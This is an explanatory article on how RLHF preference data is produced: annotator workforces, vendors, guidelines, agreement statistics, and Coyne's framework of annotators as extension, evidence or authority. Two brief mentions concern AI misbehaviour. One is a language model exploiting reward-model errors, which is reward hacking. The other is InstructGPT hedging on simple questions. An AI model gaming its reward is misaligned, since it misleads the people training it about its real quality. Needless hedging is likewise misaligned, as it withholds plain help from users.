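# Who Produces RLHF Preference Data, and How Their Working Conditions Shape It

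## How preference data is made, and by whom

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a second model that predicts how well people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will like. ChatGPT and Claude were both trained this way. The method is most useful for tasks such as writing a short story or a letter of condolence, where a program can't check the answer the way it can test whether code runs.

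Annotators, who compare or rate the answers, may be paid or unpaid. Most annotators for the best-known models are paid, and they work through companies that few users of those models have heard of.

### From a choice to a score

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt (a user's request), with a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to language models. In the example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model's answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other answer, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so a current source is worth checking. The person who compared them preferred the second.

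Annotators often do more than pick the better of two answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, they graded each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. They could also reject both answers, and they wrote a sentence or two giving their reasons. Training usually uses little of this detail. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary signal, with one answer chosen and one rejected, so a strong preference counts the same as a near tie. Both answers may be wrong, since "chosen" only means preferred to the other, but the model can still learn something from the pair.

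The reward model turns these pairs into a scale. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for an output that gives a single number, r, for any prompt and answer. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

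where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over all the pairs, the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability of the person's actual choice is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313 (using natural logarithms). With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313. Training also applies a correction about 2.7 times as large in the second case, so the pairs that the reward model gets wrong change it most. Adding ten to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference enters the formula.

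Lambert gives an equivalent form of the loss, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). The version in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) has the two scores the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would assign a loss of 1.313 to the reward model that agreed with the annotator and train it to favour rejected answers.

Once the reward model works, it replaces the annotators in scoring answers. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from its starting version, because it may otherwise exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly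 on the pairs.

A standard reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer. The formula has no term for who made the choice, what instructions they had, or how many pairs they had already compared that day. If two annotators disagree for good reasons, the model can only represent the disagreement as noise around a single score.

### Guidelines, gold questions and agreement

Developers try to control that noise before it reaches the reward model, starting with written guidelines that tell paid annotators how to judge. Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, agreed before work starts between the developer and the data vendor, the company that recruits and manages the annotators. Wang and colleagues told annotators judging multilingual answers to penalise replies in the wrong language, and those judging code to consider whether it had enough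 comments and followed established style. Annotators could search the internet to check facts but could not consult a language model.

Guidelines can also ask annotators to rely on their own opinions instead of a common standard. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset whose instructions told annotators: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Both datasets consist of preference pairs from annotators whom vendors hired, but the choices in Community Alignment are meant to record personal taste, while those in the first dataset record how trained people applied a standard.

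Project managers use gold questions, which have a pre-approved answer, to check whether annotators follow the guidelines. For the dataset behind *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images by how much people are likely to prefer them, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images. Annotators then had to match the approved answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set before they could start work. Other gold questions test only whether annotators are reading. In Community Alignment's training phase, 9.4% of the tasks had one relevant answer and several absurd ones, such as a recipe and a joke in response to a request for a school science essay. The organisers removed anyone who failed two of these tests, and over the whole project they removed more than 350 people for failing various checks. The test based on the artists' judgments may well exclude annotators with unusual taste,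 who would easily pass the science-essay test.

The other routine check is inter-annotator agreement, how often annotators give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage can mislead when one label dominates, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two annotators who validated materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, agreed on 97.75% of the judgements in one check. Almost all their labels were the same, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.010, slightly worse than chance. In another check they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. Agreement is lower for ordinary preference pairs. *TaP* (2025), a study of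 automated preference labelling, reports raw agreement close to 80% among its human annotators, which would be a kappa of about 0.6 if there were two equally common labels.

The meaning of much higher agreement figures depends on what the researchers removed first. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a variant that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They collected three to five judgements for each pair, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two steps apart. They cite this filtering as one reason for the high figure. It is a sensible way to clean a training set, but the 0.89 measures agreement among the remaining judgements and is little guide to how often the original annotators agreed.

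### The contract and its weekly batches

Developers who buy preference data receive it in batches. Lambert gives the example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. In the first weeks, the developer inspects the data and discards much of it, and the two sides adjust the guidelines. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model, but deliveries continue even if it isn't. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never enters a final model.

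Developers collect preference data in a hurry partly for technical reasons. The data works best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a batch becomes less useful as the model changes. Vendors also schedule annotators weeks or months ahead, and a developer who needs data in a popular field such as mathematics or coding cannot easily postpone the work. As a result, annotators follow guidelines that may change from one week to the next.

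The vendor may also affect the labels. Scale AI managed the annotators for the general, science and coding parts of the NVIDIA dataset, and a translation company called Translated managed those for the multilingual part. Scale's annotators mostly rated one answer "better" than the other, while the ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, but they also say the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. The dataset cannot separate the two explanations because no set of prompts went to both vendors.

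### Four sources of judgements

Developers and researchers get preference data from four sources: contracted workforces; open crowd-work platforms, where anyone may take up a posted task; volunteers; and people who use an AI product for their own purposes. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though most cells have exceptions.

| Source | Who picks the prompt | Who receives pay | Who checks the work | What the person knows about its use |
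|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted workforce | Developer or vendor; sometimes the annotator | The annotator, through the vendor | Vendor's reviewers, sometimes the developer | Often little; the client may be anonymous |
| Open crowd-work platform | The researcher or firm that posts the task | The worker | Whoever posted the task | What the posting discloses |
| Volunteers | Usually the volunteer | Nobody | The project or site, often lightly | That the judgement goes to a public project or ranking |
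| Users of a product | The user, for a task of their own | Nobody | Nobody at the time; the developer may filter later | Seldom whether a vote trains a model or only compares two |

Contracted annotators may know very little about the projects they work on. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge, describes one such case, a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya. Dzieza spoke with dozens of workers for the feature, according to Longreads. Katya joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. Other workers later reviewed the results. Managers called the customer "the client" and didn't tell her whose model it was or what the project was for. This degree of secrecy is a choice, since Community Alignment's annotators also came through a vendor and their instructions said that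 their input would help shape future AI-generated content.

The distinction between a contracted workforce and an open platform is not sharp. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, list Scale AI, Surge AI and the research platform Prolific together as sources of crowd-workers. The two arrangements differ mainly in supervision. Eckman and colleagues write that annotators commonly receive a PDF of instructions, start immediately and have their work checked only afterwards. They recommend a gold set that people must pass before starting. Each item usually gets about three labels. The human study for *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge video, is typical. It used three annotators for each pair and attention checks in 10% of the sample, and one failed check voided all of a worker's ratings.

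Volunteer data comes from projects such as Open Assistant, an early public effort to build a free chatbot, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and may declare a tie. Nobody pays the visitors, but their votes have commercial value. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of offering model comparisons to businesses.

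Consumer feedback, the judgements people leave while using a product for their own tasks, takes the least effort to give. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers so they can pick the better one, and many other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures, and the user's selection becomes a label. The dataset behind *HPSv3* combines such selections, collected from Discord, with judgements from annotators who had passed an entry test.

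More often the mixing happens inside a single pair. The prompts in the NVIDIA dataset came from collections of real conversations with chatbots. Seventeen newer models answered them, and paid annotators then judged the answers to questions other people had asked. In her second project, Katya similarly graded chatbot conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Annotators in this position have to guess what the user wanted. There is also an argument for having different people write the prompts and judge the answers. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether one person should do both, since someone who wrote the prompt may reward a model for agreeing with them.

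### The paid workforce in 2025 and 2026

Public preference datasets have come to include many more annotators. Anthropic's 2022 dataset had 115, of whom 28 supplied most of the comparisons. Community Alignment had 3,603 in five countries, and half of them made 67 comparisons or fewer. The NVIDIA dataset had more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions.

The only figures for the commercial workforce come from the vendors themselves, and they are hard to compare. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers, has become one of the largest vendors. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), put its network at more than five million experts in November 2026, when investors valued the company at $20 billion. But 凤凰网 reports that, by the company's own count, about 30,000 people worked on the platform in a given week. The two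 numbers come from different months, but the weekly figure is well under 1% of the network, and it is the better guide to how many people do the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other platforms in the same trade. Their customers are few and very large. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have paid Scale AI and similar firms billions of dollars, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for close to $15 billion.

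These firms increasingly want credentials. The NVIDIA project required a relevant degree for science questions and software work experience for coding questions. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI developers. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports recruitment of specialists at $100 an hour or more. Those rates are for scarce professions, not the workforce as a whole. Journalists also do this work, which the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens to editing because it involves deciding whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

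According to 凤凰网, the shift happened because chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to be useful. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field consists of. Much specialist work in 2026 is of this kind, like Katya's lists of criteria, and produces no preference pairs. The vendors' headcounts therefore overstate the number of people who compare answers, though nobody outside the industry can estimate by how much.

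Outsiders can establish very little else. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. Outsiders don't even know what share of the judgements used in the newest systems comes from humans rather than other AI models. Laboratories normally keep their guidelines private. OpenAI published a set for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later took it down, but Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Eckman and colleagues call on researchers to publish their instructions, screenshots of the labelling screen and their rules for selecting annotators, much as survey organisations do.

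In 2023, Lambert and colleagues listed questions that such openness might help answer. They asked whether preferences expressed in a professional setting can match what the researchers intended, and whether they carry over to the people who will use the model. They also asked how paid annotators compare with volunteers, how the interface's effect could be measured in the data, and whether labelling pair after pair shifts a person's own preferences. Their last question was whether crowd-workers told to follow a particular set of preferences follow the instructions or "their innate values". In a 2026 lecture, Lambert still listed the questions about workplaces, volunteers and instructions as open.

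## Should paid annotators supply the developer's judgement or their own?

A developer who wants annotators to follow instructions has to hire and check them differently from one who wants their own opinions. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of how they had collected preference data. OpenAI's researchers looked for annotators whose judgements would match their own, while Anthropic's mostly let annotators decide for themselves what made an answer helpful or harmful. The accounts are too old to show how either company works today, but they show what each choice involves in practice.

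### Applying the developer's rules

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, after a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the flagging and the ranking, and a grade of 6 for the replies, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

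Once hired, an annotator typically saw four to nine answers to one prompt and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking collected comparisons quickly, since nine answers yield 36 pairs. To save money, usually only one person ranked each set. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, so annotators had to infer what a stranger wanted and skip the prompt if they couldn't tell.

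The guidelines asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These qualities can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. While collecting the training data, the researchers told annotators to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared most about those qualities. Under the evaluation guidelines, a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one, such as medical advice or a loan application. The researchers answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that turned out to be confusing.

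An annotator could therefore have given the same two answers opposite labels in training and in evaluation without changing their mind. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote that the labels also carried the annotators' preferences, as influenced by the instructions, the fact that this was a paid job, and who was giving the instructions.

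One argument for having annotators apply the developer's judgement is that a reward model gives each response a single score, so disagreement between annotators becomes noise. Written rules give annotators who favour caution and those who favour directness the same standard, and the developer can test whether they apply it. Rules also make a model's odd habits easier to trace. InstructGPT tended to hedge when asked simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty. A developer can change such an instruction and collect new labels, but has no instruction to change if annotators were following their own taste.

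Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the developer remains responsible when annotators only carry out its judgement. A developer can hardly blame contractors for following rules it wrote. When annotators judge independently, the developer has some grounds for not interfering with them, and it is less clear who should answer for a harmful output.

The published figures give less support to the claim of consistency. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% (±1.5) of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors, took no screening test and produced no training data, yet agreed with one another 77.3% (±1.3) of the time. These figures make it hard to argue that careful selection made the annotators more consistent. They don't show that the screening failed, because it tested for agreement with the researchers rather than among annotators, and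 the two groups may have judged different answers. Much more consistency may not have been possible, since the researchers themselves had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time in an earlier project on summarising text.

A test with reward models is more encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices had been in the training data, so most of what the reward models had learned was common to the annotators. This common standard could have come from the guidelines or from tastes the annotators already shared. Separating the two requires an experiment in which the guidelines and the annotators' own preferences favour different responses.

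### Leaving annotators to judge

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic mostly let annotators interpret helpfulness and harmfulness "as they see fit". Annotators held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful reply.

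The researchers recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open crowd-work platform, and later also through Upwork. They read samples of the most productive workers' conversations and kept working with people whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, without requiring anyone's labels to match their own. They conjectured that someone who writes well and raises interesting subjects will probably also be a good judge of answers. Reading samples was also much less work than checking labels.

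The researchers had tried other checks, including having annotators review each other's conversations. Annotators who often discussed difficult topics tended to get low agreement scores, because the two replies were harder to tell apart. Dropping annotators for disagreeing would have removed some of the most useful ones. Gold questions carry a similar risk, since an annotator who knows something the researchers don't will look like a bad one.

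The researchers later compared their own choices with the annotators' on about 320 pairs. They agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor, though they suspected that the sample was unusually hard. Yet the reward model trained on the annotators' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. On a separate set of comparisons that the researchers had written earlier, it picked the approved answer 86% of the time, while another team had reported an average of 75% for people. Individual annotators' mistakes may have partly cancelled out across many thousands of choices, as the researchers had hoped when they wrote of the "wisdom of the crowd". The 86% measures closeness to the researchers' answers, so it is encouraging for a developer who wants a cheap way to apply its own standard, but it is little evidence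 of whether the annotators' own values were worth having.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the 63% as the rate of agreement among Anthropic's annotators, and write that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other. In both cases, the original comparison was between annotators and the company's researchers. The difference matters because annotators could agree with each other almost perfectly while disagreeing with the developer, which would suggest that they share a view the developer doesn't hold.

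Anthropic's annotators were also less free than the quotation suggests. They received written instructions, with worked examples, never to reward a false statement, to be suspicious of web links, and to expect a polite refusal of highly inappropriate requests. They often preferred answers with dead links anyway. The regular annotators heard from the researchers on Slack every day and discussed difficult cases there, much as OpenAI's did in their chat room. Both companies gave guidance, so the clearest difference between them is whom they selected.

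Bai and colleagues at Anthropic left annotators to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" because they were testing a training method. They did not argue that annotators had a right to decide how a chatbot should behave. They wrote that researchers shouldn't settle that question alone, and suggested that an independent organisation might build a dataset with more of society involved.

### How few people decided

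In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and objected that "so few voices have so much power" over how language models behave. Most of the papers used fewer than 100 people. Five people supplied half the data for WebGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to answer questions by browsing the web. According to the review, 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's dataset.

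In the original account, about 20 Mechanical Turk workers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers picked out the most productive people for vetting. The researchers then hired more people on Upwork and ended up with around 30 regular workers. A demographic survey covered 115 general workers and, separately, 28 regular ones. Other accounts take these numbers to mean that there were 115 annotators in total, of whom 28 supplied most of the comparisons.

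These corrections only slightly weaken the objection. The batches that Bai and colleagues list add up to about 162,000 comparisons. If 30 people had made four-fifths of them, they would have averaged about 4,300 each, far more than a typical annotator made for Community Alignment.

How much it matters that annotators are few and not chosen by the public depends on whether they apply the developer's rules or their own judgement. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that researchers could talk to its members often. If annotators are only applying rules, 40 may be enough, and the power lies with the researchers who wrote the rules, who are even fewer and also not chosen by the public. The objection applies more directly to Anthropic's dataset, where the annotators' own understanding of harm was supposed to count. All the Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States, and in the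 survey 82% of the general workers and 68% of the regulars described themselves as white.

If the developer doesn't define terms such as "helpful" and "harmless", each annotator has to decide what they mean before labelling a pair. In their review, Kirk and colleagues argue that people can all endorse these words because they are so abstract, and each person gives them a different meaning.

### Asking more people

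Several of the same researchers then built PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. Two samples of about 300 people each were matched to the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers ran 33 separate national studies for the rest of the world so that the countries with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate.

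Participants filled in a survey about themselves and about how they thought an AI should behave. They then had up to six conversations on subjects of their choice, with prompts to talk about their values in some and about something controversial in others. They rated the answers of up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. A code links each rating to the participant's survey, so later users of the data can see who disagreed with whom and train a model for one person instead of an average. *PRISM-X*, a later project on personalised models, uses the data this way.

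People disagreed even about the same question. Those who asked whether God exists, in near-identical prompts, included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. The ranking of the 21 models also changed with the sample. A version of Llama fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a version of Mistral rose seven among those from Africa.

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model by average rating, and checked how well that model suited other people. Groups of 10, 20 or 50 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that served the population worse. Groups of 100 men were also more likely to do this than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to do slightly better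 than representative groups for the population as a whole, but they left non-white participants worse off.

This is more direct evidence for the objection than a headcount, although choosing among finished models is much simpler than labelling the data to train one. It also shows a limit to what a better sample can do. Even the model Americans chose most often had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others, so with any single model, most people would have preferred something else at least some of the time.

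PRISM is still a sample of English-speaking crd-workers, and it leans white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues call the participation "thin", because the people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits. They add that effective participation means being heard as well as asked. No developer had promised to follow the preferences of PRISM's participants.

### Extension, evidence and authority

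Coyne separates three roles that annotators can play. In the first, extension, they copy the developer's judgement in cases the developer has no time to look at. If the developer thinks they got a case wrong, it can overrule them. In the second, evidence, annotators tell the developer something it didn't know, so it would be irrational to ignore them just because they disagree. They may know a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or know what a community believes or prefers. In the third, authority, annotators have standing to decide, which gives the developer a reason to follow their decision even if it still thinks they are mistaken.

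Annotators don't get authority just by being hired. Coyne suggests that they must be a random or representative group, like a small legislature, and that the developer must agree to be bound by them. PRISM comes closer to the first condition than the 2022 datasets do, but it doesn't meet the second.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting data. The table follows Coyne's recommendations, with evidence divided according to what it is about.

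| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold questions and inter-annotator agreement | One label; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Inter-annotator agreement | Usually one label |
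| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold questions nor agreement | A fair voting rule, perhaps a majority |

In ordinary practice, the choice matters most for how annotators' work is checked. Gold questions and high inter-annotator agreement are signs of quality only if there is one right answer to find. If annotators are there to represent a divided public, high agreement may mean that the developer has chosen the wrong people.

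### One question in three roles

Suppose a user asks for a plan for a week-long fast. Answer A is a plan with warnings about who shouldn't try it. Answer B is a refusal with a suggestion to see a doctor. A developer asks 100 annotators which answer is more harmful, and 60 of them pick A.

If the annotators' role is extension, the developer already has a view, or would have one if it thought about the case. If its policy allows risky but legal health advice with warnings, the 60 annotators made a mistake. The developer should correct their labels, clarify the guidelines and perhaps stop using people who keep getting such cases wrong. The split is useful only as a sign that the guidelines were confusing.

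If the annotators' role is to give evidence about facts, the developer wants to know whether the plan is likely to hurt people. It should ask doctors and people who have had eating disorders, since Coyne notes that those exposed to a harm can often foresee it better than outsiders. If they think A is dangerous, the developer has a reason to change its policy. Asking several people also helps, because if three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right 78.4% of the time. The gain disappears if they all share the same misconception, and if each is right less than half the time, the majority will be right even less often than one person.

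The developer might instead want to know what the community considers harmful. In that case, the 60% figure is the result it needs, and reducing it to a single verdict discards the size of the majority. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% chance that B wins corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer records only that B won, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past 0.41, so training will push the scores further apart than the community's opinion justifies.

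Under the authority view, a representative group decides whether the model should be allowed to give out such plans at all, and the developer complies even if its own researchers and the doctors would have decided differently. The decision still has to rest on a reasonable idea of what "harmful" means. A simple majority would rule out answer A. But suppose many of the other 40 fast for religious reasons and lose every vote of this kind. The developer would then need to argue that majority rule is fair to them, and it couldn't show that by surveying more people.

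### When the roles get mixed

Coyne warns developers against combining these roles carelessly. Authority and extension can't be combined, because selecting annotators for agreeing with the developer destroys the independence that their authority depends on. Extension and evidence usually conflict because they aim at different standards, but not when the developer wants to match an outside standard, such as the community's idea of offensiveness. Evidence and authority are the easiest to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because jurors are chosen at random.

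Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension and Anthropic's dataset as mainly evidence, but finds some mixing in both. Coyne's criticism of Anthropic seems fair, since its daily discussions of hard cases diluted the independent judgement it had selected people for. The criticism of InstructGPT is weaker. Coyne takes the screening for sensitive speech as a sign that OpenAI also wanted evidence, but the flagging test measured agreement with the researchers' own labels, which is extension. Only the question about which groups a candidate could judge for supports Coyne's reading. Ouyang and colleagues had said that they wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so this looks like the exception Coyne allows, in which the developer aims to match somebody else's standard.

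The two roles can be hard to separate in other cases. In 2022 DeepMind asked annotators whether a chatbot had broken specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Coyne treats this as evidence, because whether an answer contains financial advice is a matter of fact. But the annotators were also carrying out DeepMind's policy, so it may be more accurate to say that DeepMind chose the rules and the annotators reported whether the chatbot had broken them.

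Vague instructions can unintentionally mix the roles. An annotator told that answers should be helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests this could partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. All 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey said the instructions were clear, but two people can each find an instruction clear and still understand it differently.

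The most serious risk is that a developer describes the process misleadingly. A company could say that it had left difficult questions to experts or the public, while choosing annotators who agreed with it and correcting those who didn't. People who never had much say would then appear to share the blame for a harmful answer. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

### Different roles for different questions

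Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities instead of asking for one overall judgement, and giving annotators the role that suits each quality. For tone, annotators can act as an extension of the developer, because there is no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Judging whether a dose of medicine is right requires evidence from people with medical knowledge, while judging whether it is offensive to repeat a popular song's lyrics requires evidence about what the community thinks.

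For political controversies, Coyne recommends authority. The example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The question has a factual answer, as Coyne accepts, but the decision to refuse is also political. A representative group could vote for refusal, and the model would then withhold the truth because the public preferred that. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will want to limit authority to questions that have no factual answer.

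Anthropic's experiments give some practical support for splitting. Its researchers collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A single label for "better" would have hidden that conflict. Models trained on both kinds of data learned to handle both, so collecting the data separately doesn't require training separate models.

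Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much each quality should count, but replies that any method has to weigh them somehow, so developers should also ask which role annotators should have in the weighing. In 2022, both companies made that decision themselves. OpenAI's researchers told annotators which quality to put first, and Anthropic's chose how to mix the two datasets. Annotators may therefore be free to decide what counts as harmful without influencing how much harmlessness matters.

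Extension is also the role an AI model can most easily take over. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. If annotators only apply written rules, a model may be able to do it more cheaply. Coyne notes a variation in which members of the public choose the principles. That would give them a say over the rules, which neither InstructGPT's annotators nor Anthropic's had, without asking them to label thousands of pairs.

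The public datasets of 2025 still differ on whether annotators supply the developer's judgement or their own. In Coyne's terms, NVIDIA's annotators were mainly an extension of the company, though its demand for credentials better fits using them as a source of evidence. Community Alignment's annotators gave evidence about what people like. The specialists whom vendors now recruit seem to provide evidence about facts, but when they write criteria for other people to apply, those people become an extension of the specialists' judgement. Outsiders can't tell which role annotators play for the leading commercial models, because the guidelines are mostly private.

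## The case for volunteers and ordinary users

Paid annotators often judge answers to other people's questions, so they have to guess what the user wanted. Supporters of unpaid data prefer to ask the person who had the question. That person knows what they wanted, has no supervisor to satisfy, and probably resembles the people the model will serve, since they already use a model. In Coyne's terms, they can give evidence about what users want by reporting on themselves.

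Some supporters also think ordinary people should have a say in how AI develops. LMArena, the company now called Arena, argues that preferences are subjective and diverse, so "everyone should have the ability to contribute to AI progress". The unpaid projects differ considerably in how far they live up to these arguments.

### Choosing pictures for oneself

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image generation, makes the most explicit argument about motives. It argues that crowd-workers lack the intrinsic motivation to invent creative prompts, and that they can't tell which picture better meets someone else's needs because they don't know what that person intended by the prompt. Instead of hiring annotators, the researchers built a web app for generating pictures and advertised it on social media.

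A user types a description, gets two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and this repeats until the user changes the description. Instead of pay, users get a new picture after each choice to compare with the best so far.

The researchers policed users' behaviour but did not check their taste. They required users to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once or made choices implausibly fast. They also capped each person at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices, an average of about 150 each.

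To test how well outsiders could predict these users' choices, Kirstain et al. asked their own friends and colleagues to try. This group scored 68.0%, against 56.8% for random guessing (a tie could earn half a point). PickScore, a model trained on other choices from the app, scored 70.5%. The researchers concluded that real users, rather than expert annotators, should set the standard.

The outsiders' low score fits the claim that they didn't know the user's intention, but inconsistent choices by users would also lower it. PickScore had no access to the user's intention either, so its small lead probably came from training on what people on the app tended to like. The test therefore supports learning from people who resemble the users at least as much as it supports asking the author of the prompt. It gives no direct evidence about the effect of pay, because the outsiders weren't paid crowd-workers.

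Researchers still use the dataset. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a second version with 851,293 pairs. An anonymous code links each choice to a user, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could study individual tastes. For each of the 631 users with the most pairs, it held back 50 pairs and tried to predict those choices from the rest of the user's history.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant aimed to give independent researchers the kind of human feedback that a few large laboratories kept to themselves. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations as well as judging them. The organisers divided the work into small tasks, so that little was lost when somebody left:

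1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. This was so popular that a lottery decided which prompts to continue.
2. Other volunteers labelled the prompt for spam, breaches of the guidelines and quality.
3. Volunteers added replies, playing either the assistant or the person talking to it.
4. Others labelled those replies in the same way.
5. Volunteers ranked the assistant replies to the same message from best to worst.

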